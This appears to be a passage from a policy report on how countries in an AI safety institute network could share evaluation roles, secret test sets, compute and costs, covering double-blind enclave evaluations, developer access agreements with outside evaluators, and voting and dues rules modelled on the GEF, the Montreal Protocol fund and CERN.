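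Requiring every participant to lead a category would be the condition with the greatest drawbacks. With nine participants, the 156 tasks would split into groups of about 17, and nine different scoring rules would make the overall results almost meaningless. Kenya could instead lead a group of tasks on mobile-money fraud within a common framework and set the pass criteria for those tasks. Over several tests, other members could take turns leading larger parts.

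The case for specialising doesn't conflict with written terms or separate publication. The coordinator can easily write down what each participant may use and for how long, although only the developer of a closed model can promise access to it for several years. Participants can easily keep the data when the questions are public, but a held-out test set would be more likely to leak if every participant kept a copy. Checking the scorers in each language is specialist work that suits the institutes whose staff speak it.

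How well specialisation works for a member also depends on whether it could take on other roles. Canada can probably start running the tested models whenever it wants. If the Network broke up, Singapore could hire Kiswahili speakers and continue, while Kenya would have experience of reviewing but no recorded experience of running a test. Future reports could show these differences by listing the roles each institute asked for, was offered by the leaders and turned down.

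## Who should have access, and how should scarce capacity be divided?

An institute that wants to run more of its own tests needs software, questions and computing time. Countries can give everyone the software, but they have to decide who may see secret questions and how to divide the computing time.

### Four levels of access

| Shared material | Who could have it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Software, methods and practice questions | Everyone | Nobody maintains them |
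| Results | Everyone, without details that would help an attacker | Readers misinterpret them |
| Held-out test sets | All members get scores, but few people see the questions | Contamination |
| Dangerous material, such as biological or cyber test data | Vetted people who need it for their work | Misuse |

ISED advises evaluators to start from maximum transparency and then adjust what they share for each audience: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. If Kenya's institute found a trick that made a model write phishing messages, it could publish how often the model complied and send the trick only to the developer and the institute's partners in the Network.

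When a dataset is too dangerous to release, ISED suggests describing how evaluators made and validated it, perhaps with a few invented examples. A country that receives only this description can judge whether the test covers the right risk, but it cannot check the answers.

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would release information to a wider group only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. That seems the right default for a test that contains instructions for making a pathogen. But if a developer or a large state decides when confidence is high enough, a small country could wait years without learning what it has to prove. Members could avoid this by writing down the security requirements for people and machines. A poor country might meet them with two vetted specialists and one isolated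 computer.

The institutes with the best access have reasons to limit what they share. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that both institutes would serve their own interests by sharing some categories of information with the Network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case.

A test set can also be partly open. ISED recommends using the hidden part as a control. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 70% on equally hard hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published ones. Small institutes could practise on the open part without making the hidden part less useful for testing.

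### How wider membership raises exposure

If each of *n* members has an independent chance *p* of leaking a test set in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented figure of 2% for *p*, the chance is 18% for ten members, as calculated earlier, and 45% for thirty. The risk for ten members also reaches 45% if they keep the same test for three years, so a larger group has to replace its questions sooner.

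Real leaks would not be fully independent. If all thirty members used the same faulty server software, several copies might leak together, and the chance of at least one leak in a given year would be lower than 45%. But the calculation also leaves out the developers. An evaluator who tests a closed model through the company's ordinary service sends the company the questions in readable form. If ten members tested models from five companies, fifteen parties would hold the questions, and the chance of a leak would be 26%, assuming the companies were as careful as the members.

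This is a reason to limit copies of the test questions, which can be done without limiting membership. Suppose the members own 1,000 secret questions. They could give every member the full set, give each member a separate pool, or leave all the questions with one host that runs the tests for the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak, 10 members | Questions lost per year on average | Chance of a leak, 30 members | Questions lost per year on average |
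|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member holds all 1,000 | 18% | 183 | 45% | 455 |
| Each member holds its own pool | 18% | 20 | 45% | 20 |
| One host holds all 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2% | 20 |

Separate pools limit each leak to a tenth or a thirtieth of the questions, though they do not make leaks rarer. They also make scores less precise. ISED gives an interval of 74% to 89% for a score of 83% on a pool of 100 questions, while the same score on all 1,000 would have an interval of roughly 81% to 85%. Members can recover most of this precision by each testing the model on their own pool and combining the scores, but only if the pools measure the same thing, which a pool in Kiswahili and one in Hindi do not.

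On average, a single host loses no more questions than separate pools do, but it loses them all at once. The other members also depend on it for every test. Remote execution reduces this dependence if the model can be sent to wherever the questions are held. For example, hospitals using MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, run models on their own patient data, which never leaves the hospital. This is easy with a downloadable model but much harder with a closed one, because its owner does not want to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret.

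### A trial in which neither side saw the other's secrets

Google DeepMind tried a technical solution in 2026. Its August announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), describes tests of a closed Gemini model that hid the evaluators' questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. One evaluator, the non-profit institute AVERI, used unreleased questions from MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The other evaluator, Singapore AISI, used private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

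The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the cloud company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out roughly these steps:

1. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
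2. Both sides ask for the signed fingerprint and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, each with the code to run them.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out confidential lines if a program confirms that those lines use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should receive them.

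AVERI's own staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, which Google could not see, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft. In the same way, countries that contribute languages could have their native speakers mark answers without showing the developer the questions or the marking scheme.

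The trial was less secure than the design. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything, because Google's code used proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint report, so the company under test supplied the model, the cloud and part of the proof that the cloud was safe. This set-up probably protects well against questions accidentally entering training data, but much less well against a company determined to cheat. Using another company's cloud would help, though everyone would still have to trust the chip makers. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that this kind of computing usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

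Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also fitted on a single H100 graphics processor. The largest models need many processors working together, which the trial did not test. The extra computing is less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues think the bottleneck is the human work of legal agreements and code review. This is difficult for small institutes, which are short of people who can do that work. A group could share the work by negotiating one standard contract and reviewing one set of code for all its members to use.

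Progress has been fairly quick. In 2024 UK AISI and Anthropic tried an earlier version on GPT-2, an old public model, using five rows of a public dataset. The 2026 trial protected things that both sides wanted to keep secret. NIST had already agreed in March 2026 to use OpenMined's software in its own evaluation research. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* goes further by proposing that evaluators study a model's internal computations in an enclave without receiving its weights.

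### Dividing 1,000 test runs

Suppose five countries share a system that can do 1,000 runs a year, where a run is one model's pass through one set of tests. Country A pays 50% of the budget, B 20%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. They ask for 400, 150, 250, 100 and 300 runs respectively, for a total of 1,200.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
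| By contribution | 500 | 200 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Half equal, half by contribution | 350 | 200 | 175 | 150 | 125 |
| By need, cutting every request by a sixth | 333 | 125 | 208 | 83 | 250 |
| Half and half, with unused runs passed on | 367 | 150 | 200 | 100 | 183 |

If agents' results vary so much that each model must take a set of tests eight times, E can test six models with its 50 runs under the second rule and fifteen with its 125 runs under the third. B gets 200 runs under each of the first three rules because its contribution is exactly average, so it might be a good chair for the negotiation.

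Equal shares are simple and treat the members as equals, but A may leave. If the 1,000 runs cost $100,000, A pays $100 a run when shares follow contributions, $143 under the half-and-half rule and $250 under equal shares. If A could do the same work alone for $160 a run, it would accept the half-and-half rule but leave under equal shares, taking half the budget with it. At that price, the members could share up to five-eighths of the runs equally, and the rest by contribution, before A would do better alone.

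Dividing by need looks fairest to E, which has little money and several languages to test, but members can easily inflate their requests. If E asked for 600 runs instead of 300 and the other four were honest, its share would rise from 250 to 400, and each of theirs would fall by a fifth. Once the others noticed, they would inflate their requests too. The group could measure need by something harder to exaggerate, such as the number of languages without an adequate test, although members would then argue about what counts as adequate.

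The last rule in the table avoids much of this problem. Each country has a guaranteed share, but B and D do not need all of theirs, so they return 50 runs each. The other three divide these 100 runs in proportion to their shortfalls. E ends up with 183 runs, and exaggerating its request could only get it more of the spare 100. The rule works only if countries return runs early enough for others to use them.

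Shared capacity can also be divided by scientific merit, with reviewers ranking proposals rather than countries. A proposal to test fraud in Kiswahili might win easily if nobody had done it before. But merit also favours institutes with the staff and experience to write good proposals, most of which already have capacity of their own.

EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers, divides capacity according to both financial contribution and merit. Half the capacity of LUMI, its machine in Finland, belongs to the countries that helped pay for it, in proportion to their contributions, and each country distributes its share in its own way. EuroHPC distributes the other half through open calls, in which outside experts rank the larger scientific proposals. Researchers who only want to test or adapt their software can use a shorter procedure that mainly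 checks technical points.

If the five countries used LUMI's split, E would be guaranteed only 25 runs, a fifth of what it gets from half and half. To make up the difference, it would have to win 100 of the 500 runs awarded on merit. A group that copied EuroHPC could reserve some merit-based runs for first-time applicants, or pair those applicants with an experienced institute to write the proposal. It would also need something like the shorter procedure, because scientific review can take months, and a test that starts that long after a model's release may be too late to be useful.

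### Why companies can refuse

Unlike a fishing community that has agreed on quotas, countries that agree on how to divide 1,000 runs could still have no model to test, because a company owns each closed model and can refuse access. Researchers who probe a model also risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to earlier work that Adan and colleagues cite. An evaluator who depends on a company may also avoid findings that would annoy it, even if the company never asks it to.

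In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators considerably more access, but set the terms themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses the most advanced models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

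A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the terms for Apollo Research. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project.

| Company and evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
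| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks on site, studying OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce will report to the company and the public |

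Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

Critics said OpenAI's programme was much narrower than the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the assessments and that no standards for them exist yet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual researchers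 and sets different terms for each organisation. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection also applies to Anthropic, since both companies choose their reviewers.

None of the organisations in these agreements is a national institute, and the companies could end the arrangements or offer worse terms next year. METR's terms show that a developer can give up its veto over publication and still protect its secrets. But METR's access doesn't give anyone else a right to the same access. If a British or Singaporean institute gets similar access under contract, its partners in the Network will see only what the contract allows it to share.

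A developer's home government can also block access. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that the US administration had applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Such controls could prevent a foreign institute from testing a model even if the developer was willing. An enclave on American soil might ease the concern, since the weights would stay in the country, but the US government would still have to agree.

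### What smaller countries can bargain with

Most countries cannot order a developer to submit to tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen countries without a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions it found are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings.

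These countries do have hospitals, schools and ministries that buy from AI developers. Suppose each agreement to support outside testers costs a developer 10 units, and one country's public contracts are worth 3 units to it. A country that demands access on its own will fail, because the developer would rather lose 3 than spend 10. If five countries make access a condition of their contracts and accept one joint agreement, the developer would lose 15 by refusing and spend 10 by agreeing, so it should agree. But the coalition is fragile, because a discount that persuades two members to drop the condition leaves only 9 at stake, and the developer can refuse again.

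The threat also has to be credible. A ministry that already depends on a model would hurt itself by giving it up, unless a competitor or a downloadable model could do the same job. Conditions are therefore easiest to impose before a large purchase. The conditions one country wins may also not extend to others. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere but supply the fuller safety documents only where the law requires them. A developer could likewise give testers access only where it has to, which is another reason for countries to negotiate together.

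The EU is the strongest partner for such a coalition because its rules are binding, and its AI Office already belongs to the Network. When the Office evaluates a model, it could ask for tests in languages that matter to other members. But its legal powers exist to protect people in the EU, and it may not be able to use them for anyone else.

Good tests may also be useful to developers. Singapore was able to test Gemini with questions that Google never saw, even without a large market. It had a capable institute and a set of questions about harms that outsiders might miss, and Google gained a more credible result than its own tests could provide. This evidence is encouraging, but it is limited because Singapore is unusually well equipped, the model was small, and Google had a commercial interest in promoting its secure cloud.

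A more ambitious option is to depend less on the companies. *AI Multilateralism*, by Taylor and Tan, proposes that a small coalition of middle powers and public-interest partners build and jointly own computing, data, models and evaluation tools within 36 months. Shared computing would make it easier to test downloadable models without anyone's permission, but the coalition would still need agreements with developers to test closed ones.

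In agreements with AI companies, smaller institutes should probably seek publication rights before asking to place staff inside the company. Six people working full-time at one company would use up most of a small institute's staff, and testing for phishing in Kiswahili doesn't require people on site. Anthropic's middle tier of access, as CNA describes it, would suit such an institute better. Evaluators in that tier receive more information than those in the lowest tier and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

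## How should votes and costs be divided among unequal members?

Countries that share test runs, or bargain with a developer as a group, will sometimes disagree about what to test, what to spend and what to publish. The public summaries of existing AI arrangements give no voting rules, so they offer little guidance on settling these disagreements. Two environmental funds and a physics laboratory have dealt with the same problem for decades, and their founding rules are public.

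### Equal votes, consensus and weighted votes

In the example of five countries sharing 1,000 test runs, A pays 50% of the budget, B 20%, C 15%, D 10% and E 5%. If each country has one vote and a simple majority decides, C, D and E can pass a budget over the objections of A and B, which pay 70% of it. Equal votes respect the legal equality of states and give small members a real say, but A would probably leave if it were often outvoted in this way.

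Consensus means that a decision passes if no member formally objects. This suits sovereign states, because governments tend to be slow to carry out decisions they opposed, and nobody can outvote a small member. But one member can hold up all the others, and a text that everyone accepts may be too vague to use. Consensus doesn't remove inequality either. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit, 2004) points out that the Bank's board rarely votes, but its members all know who would win if it did.

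Votes at the World Bank mostly follow members' financial shares. In 2004 the United States held 16.4% of the votes, enough to block any change to the Bank's founding articles, because a change needed 85%. Weighting votes by contribution reassures the countries that pay, but it lets them ignore members whose cooperation the organisation needs.

Weighting votes by population treats people, rather than governments, as equals. But a populous country, such as China in WAICO, could then dominate a group as thoroughly as a rich country could. Population weights also give no extra say to the members that pay most, so they may pay less.

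A double majority requires a proposal to win two counts, such as support from a majority of members and from members who together pay a majority of contributions. This prevents either many small members or a few large contributors from passing a proposal alone. It also makes deadlock more likely, because a proposal can fail on either count.

### How much a vote is worth

A member can have votes but no power to change the result. In 1958, the Council of the European Economic Community had 17 votes, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 to pass. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other five countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

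The Banzhaf index measures a member's power to change the outcome of a vote. It is the number of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined them, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

Suppose the five countries have votes in proportion to their payments (A has 50, B 20, C 15, D 10 and E 5) and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A wins with any partner, and the other four can't win without A because they have only 50 votes between them. A can choose one partner in 4 ways, two in 6, three in 4 and all four in 1, which makes 15 winning coalitions. A's vote is decisive in all 15. B's vote is decisive only when B is A's sole partner, which happens once, and the same is true of C, D and E. That makes 19 decisive votes in total, so A has 15/19 of the power and each of the others has 1/19, even though B pays four times as much as E.

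Suppose that at least three members must also agree. A needs two or more partners, which leaves 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 winning coalitions, and A is still decisive in all of them. B is decisive when it and one other country join A, which can happen in three ways. The same is true of each of the other smaller members, so the total is 11 + 4 × 3 = 23. A therefore has 11/23 and each of the others has 3/23. A keeps its veto, but it now needs the support of two countries instead of one.

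| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Can A block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, three of five needed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | No |
| Weighted votes, 51 of 100 needed | 79% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| Weighted votes, 67 of 100 needed | 52% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 5% | Yes |
| 51 of 100, and at least three members | 48% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | Yes |
| A limited to 40 votes, 46 of 90 needed | 57% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 4% | No |

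With a threshold of 67, power roughly matches payment, which B and C would like, but D and E gain nothing. Limiting A to 40 votes removes its veto, but the other four can pass a decision without A only if they all agree.

Small changes in payment can have large effects on voting power. If B cut its payment by one point, A would have more than half the votes and could decide everything alone. If E paid one point more, the four members other than A could together outvote it, and each one's share of voting power would rise from 1/19 to 1/11. A group whose votes follow payments should therefore recalculate the index whenever the payments change.

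The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of countries. If A and B always voted together, they would win every vote under the simple 51-vote rule, and the others would have no influence. With the three-member condition, A and B would still have to persuade one of the other three.

### Penrose's square-root rule

Weighting votes by population raises a similar problem. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, asked in 1946 how to divide voting power among countries in a world assembly so that every citizen has equal influence. A citizen's influence depends on how likely the citizen is to decide their country's position and how likely that country is to decide the assembly's vote.

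In a country with *n* voters who each choose yes or no as if by tossing a coin, the chance that one voter breaks a tie is about √(2/(π*n*)). The chance is roughly 1 in 1,250 with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 with 100 million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each has a tenth of the chance, so the country needs ten times the power to give its voters equal influence. China has roughly twenty thousand times as many people as Dominica, so it would get about 140 times as much power.

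The rule assumes that citizens decide independently, that yes and no are equally likely, and that delegates follow the majority at home. In practice, people's opinions are correlated because they share newspapers, parties and worries. This makes a near tie in a national vote much less likely, so one voter's chance of deciding the result falls almost in proportion to population. Voting power should then be proportional to population itself. The assumption about delegates also fails for an AI evaluation body, since its delegates don't follow a popular vote on questions such as how to score phishing messages.

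Weighting votes by the square root of population is a reasonable compromise between counting states and counting people, but its mathematical justification is weak for a technical body. Penrose's rule also concerns voting power rather than the number of votes, so a group that used it would have to check each member's Banzhaf index, which measures that power.

### The Global Environment Facility's double majority

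The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gives developing countries grants for environmental projects. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme dominated by the World Bank. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025* (2025) recounts that the GEF's members replaced the Bank's weighted voting in 1994 after developing countries called for more democratic decisions. Jakobeit explains that donors had to listen because they could not protect the climate or biodiversity without developing countries' cooperation. Kenya has a similar but weaker advantage when a test needs Kiswahili speakers.

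GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) sets out the current decision rules. The 32-member Council, the main governing body, first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, any Council member can require a formal vote, which passes only with the support of 60% of participating countries and of donors providing 60% of total contributions. The GEF had 183 members in 2018, so 74 countries, or donors providing more than 40% of contributions, could have blocked a decision.

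For the five countries, this rule produces the same shares of power as the 51-vote rule with three members, because A and any two others hold at least 65% of contributions. The GEF's rule counts all contributions ever made, so if A paid half the budget for ten years and then stopped, it would keep its veto for another five years while the others paid their usual amounts. This rewards past generosity, but it would suit AI evaluation poorly, because a founder's early money may have paid for tests that nobody uses any more.

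*Governance of the GEF* (Pérez del Castillo, 2009) reported that the GEF Council had never held a formal vote, and GEF (2025) still describes the Council as deciding by consensus. The voting rule may still matter. Jakobeit, drawing on work by political scientist Ngaire Woods, argues that members quietly work out how a vote would go and adjust the compromise to fit. Pérez del Castillo cautions that the chairs judge when consensus exists, and their standard can range from unanimity to a simple majority.

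The GEF's *Four-year financing commitment supports accelerated action by developing countries* reports that the fund has provided more than $27 billion. *Evaluation of the GEF Partnership and Governance Structure* (2018), by the fund's own evaluation office, found that 73% of survey respondents considered the fund effectively governed.

Small members lost influence mainly before decisions reached the Council. Every four years, donors negotiate how much they will pay and what the money is for. In Pérez del Castillo's interviews, 74% of interviewees thought these talks largely shaped the Council's priorities. In 2009 the Council agreed to let four representatives of recipient countries attend, but donors still decide how much to give. No voting rule could have made them pay more in 2026, when they pledged $3.9 billion, compared with about $5.3 billion four years earlier.

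A written guarantee can protect poor members when their votes do not. Euronews (2026) reported that at least 35% of the Global Environment Facility's main fund will go to the least developed countries and small island states in the new funding period. Countries sharing a computing budget could likewise reserve a percentage for members without their own hardware, so that small members would not have to argue for a share each year.

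### Equal blocs in the Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It pays for closing and converting factories, and for training technicians and customs officers, according to the Multilateral Fund. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, each group picks its own. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

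The committee seeks consensus first. If that fails, the rules UNEP publishes require two-thirds of those voting and a majority within each group. With all 14 members present, this means ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any four members of the same group, or any five members of the committee, can block a decision. No single country can block one, regardless of how much it pays.

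Jakobeit found that both sides' fears about this arrangement had proved largely irrelevant in practice, and that the committee had continued to work by consensus. The protocol has also achieved its purpose. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, attribute this success partly to the protocol's clear scope, so the voting rule was not the only cause.

The weak point is the small number of seats. Although the two blocs have equal power, the members of each still have to divide it among themselves. More than 140 developing countries share seven seats, so if they took turns equally, each would serve about one year in twenty. UNEP's *Decisions on Executive Committee* lists a later decision on the need for equitable geographical representation.

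Equal blocs would not suit the Network as it is, because Kenya would be the only member of the developing-country bloc and have a veto over the other nine members. Such blocs would make more sense for an arrangement as broad as the Trusted AI Commons if it acquired a budget to divide.

### One vote per country at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, gives every member state one vote but sets dues according to national income, under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953, amended 1971). Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two-thirds of the members represented and voting.

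The higher threshold deals with the main objection to equal votes. In the group of five, two-thirds means four countries, so C, D and E could no longer pass a budget for A and B to pay. A also could not block a budget alone. On these terms, CERN has roughly doubled its membership from the original twelve and built the Large Hadron Collider, which none of the smaller members could have afforded alone.

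CERN's members also choose which programmes to join. They pay only for those, which keeps costs down for small countries. But on most questions about a programme only its participants vote, so a member too poor to join has little say in it. CERN's members are much closer in wealth than Kenya and the United States, so its experience shows only that equal votes can work among moderately unequal countries.

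### Different rules for different decisions

Jakobeit suggested that the World Bank try double majorities for projects, lending programmes and staffing, but keep its existing procedures for finance and general strategy. Countries sharing AI tests could divide decisions in a similar way.

For the annual budget, a double majority would protect both the payers and the small members. For scoring answers in a particular language, CERN's programme votes are a better model, because only members that contribute to the Kiswahili tests, for example, would decide how to mark them. Two or three members could have the power to suspend a question after a suspected leak until the group meets, because the decision needs to be quick and a mistake would lose only one question.

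The GEF has a useful safeguard for routine decisions, which lets any four of its 32 Council members bring a project before the whole Council if they think it breaks the fund's rules. A group of ten institutes might similarly let any two demand a discussion of a test's design. The two could not impose their view, but the lead institute would have to explain its choices to the whole group.

### Setting the dues

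CERN's Council sets the scale of dues every three years, based on each member's average net national income over the latest three years with data. Averaging stops one unusual year from distorting the scale. The Council may cap any member's share of a programme's cost and reduce dues for countries with low income per person.

Capping the richest member's dues raises everyone else's. Suppose, in a new version of the example, that the five countries need $100,000 and set dues by income. They have 70%, 14%, 9%, 6% and 1% of their combined national income.

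| Country | By income alone | A pays at most 50% | The same, and everyone pays at least 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| B | $14,000 | $23,333 | $23,172 |
| C | $9,000 | $15,000 | $14,897 |
| D | $6,000 | $10,000 | $9,931 |
| E | $1,000 | $1,667 | $2,000 |

The ceiling saves A $20,000 and raises E's dues by two-thirds. Keeping E's dues at $1,000 would cost B, C and D only $667 in total, so a group that sets a ceiling can easily afford to protect its poorest member.

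A minimum contribution gives every member a reason to care how the group spends its money, but it should be low enough that no member has to leave because of it. In the UN's regular budget, no country pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01% each. On a budget of $100 million, the minimum would be $1,000, the maximum would be $22 million, and the limit for each of the least developed countries would be $10,000.

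If the Network's members split a shared budget of $1 million in proportion to the size of their economies, Kenya would owe about $2,000 and the United States nearly $500,000. Kenya could probably afford the dues, but it would have more difficulty paying the staff who make membership useful.

CERN also charges new members for part of what earlier members built, and uses the money to reduce the other members' payments. This is fair for a particle accelerator that lasts for decades, but makes less sense for test questions and processors that may be out of date within a few years. It would also keep out countries that could not afford to join at the start.

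### Paying in work

Some members can contribute languages, annotation (marking answers by hand) or staff more easily than money, and there are precedents for counting such contributions. States that had contributed to CERN's preparatory council "in money or in kind" and taken part in its work had a right to join the laboratory. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) counts some early co-financing towards voting power, after converting it into an equivalent grant amount.

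It is difficult to agree on a price for work that members contribute. Suppose a Kiswahili review takes 20 days, and a reviewer costs $50 a day in Nairobi and $250 in London. The work is worth $1,000 at Kenyan wages and $5,000 at British ones. If the group uses local wages, Kenya gets less credit for the same work because its people earn less. A single daily rate for each type of work would avoid this. The group should also list in advance the work it needs, or members will claim credit for translations it didn't request.

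If votes follow contributions, this pricing affects voting power as well as dues. E needed only one more point to end A's veto, and credit for a language review could provide it. A would see this and want credit for its own engineers and computers. It may be easier to let work reduce a member's dues without affecting its votes.

Lending staff is riskier. A small institute gains experience and contacts, but it may be left without one of the few people who can run its own tests. The group also needs to know whom the borrowed staff work for. CERN's convention, for example, forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

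### Depending on one payer

If A pays half the budget and leaves, the other four must double their payments to keep the same programme. If A's share had been 30%, they would need to pay 43% more. This is the main argument for a ceiling on any member's share, even though a ceiling raises dues for everyone else.

A ceiling on contributions can also prevent the group from receiving money that a member is willing to give. Olson's argument suggests that a large country may want a test suite enough to pay for nearly all of it. The group could accept the amount above the ceiling as a gift that brings no additional votes. CERN's directors may accept gifts only if the conditions are consistent with the organisation's purposes, and a similar rule would stop a donor from buying control over the scoring.

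Notice periods reduce the shock when a paying member leaves. A country that withdraws from a CERN programme normally has to stay until the end of the following financial year, and the Council can set a minimum period of participation at the start. Multi-year pledges also help, but they don't remove currency risk. Between 2014 and 2018 most GEF donors paid what they had promised, but the fund still fell short because exchange rates moved and it had not insured itself against this. A group that rents computing in dollars should keep a reserve if members pay in other currencies.

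### Setting the agenda and leading tests

Members vote on options that someone has already chosen. At the GEF, an elected co-chair serves for a year, and the post alternates between recipient and non-recipient countries. But the chief executive leads discussions of the work programme and the use of funds. GEF IEO compared the GEF with six similar organisations and found that all six had an independent chair.

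Members can also shape the agenda by controlling technical work. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that leading companies and research institutions give their home countries a dominant voice in setting technical norms. Equal votes would not change this if the same institutes always wrote the drafts. To counter it, each member could have the right to propose one test a year, with money to run a small trial of the test before the group decides.

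People who carry out the work can also lose influence as an organisation grows. The GEF's three original partner agencies used to help write its policies. By 2018 there were 18, and they mostly commented on the secretariat's documents and answered questions at Council meetings. CGIAR, a partnership for agricultural research, had a similar problem with its 15 research centres and gave their leaders seven seats on a new management board. Institutes that mark answers in joint tests could have seats on the committee that writes the marking guide.

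Rotating who leads joint tests would give more members experience, but an institute can't lead one well if it has never run a model. Velasco and colleagues recommend that the hosts of three consecutive AI summits (the previous, current and next) plan together. The same arrangement for joint tests would let Kenya work with Singapore for a year before leading, then help the next leader for a year. The lead institute would also need a computing budget, or it would still depend on a richer partner to run the test.

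Rotation helps only the countries that are allowed to take a turn. Velasco and colleagues suggest limiting the summits' main track, on governing advanced AI, to countries that meet criteria such as national AI capability and jurisdiction over leading developers. Other countries could join a broader track but would not help choose the main agenda. It is fair to require capability of countries that run difficult tests, but capability is a poor basis for deciding whose risks deserve testing.

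### Travel, staff and shared delegates

Both environmental funds pay for delegates from developing countries to attend meetings. The GEF covers its Council members' travel and living costs as necessary, and the Multilateral Fund does the same for its committee, according to UNEP. Even this support can be contentious. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 May 2026* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the GEF's Council approved the next year's budget only after consultations on travel costs.

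A delegate whose travel is paid for may still need help understanding 300 pages of technical documents. Jakobeit describes a World Bank trust fund to provide policy advice and research for the two directors from sub-Saharan Africa, who represented 22 and 24 countries. A shared analyst who worked only for the smaller members of an evaluation network might help them more than a few extra votes.

Sharing a delegate is cheaper than sending one from every country. The GEF groups most of its members into constituencies, each with one Council member and one alternate. Tuvalu, with roughly ten thousand people, held a seat in 2026. If the Council has to vote, a delegate can cast each country's vote separately, so countries that disagree can vote differently, whereas World Bank directors have to cast all their countries' votes as a unit.

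Pérez del Castillo found that 87% of the recipient countries not sitting on the GEF Council were dissatisfied with their constituencies. Some groups rarely met or passed on little information, and in many the largest vote-holder kept the seat. The GEF gave constituencies $2,000 for meetings, which was too little. The Caribbean group had 16 members, so if they had rotated the seat every three years, each country would have waited 45 years between turns. Ten countries, including the largest donors, each had a constituency to themselves.

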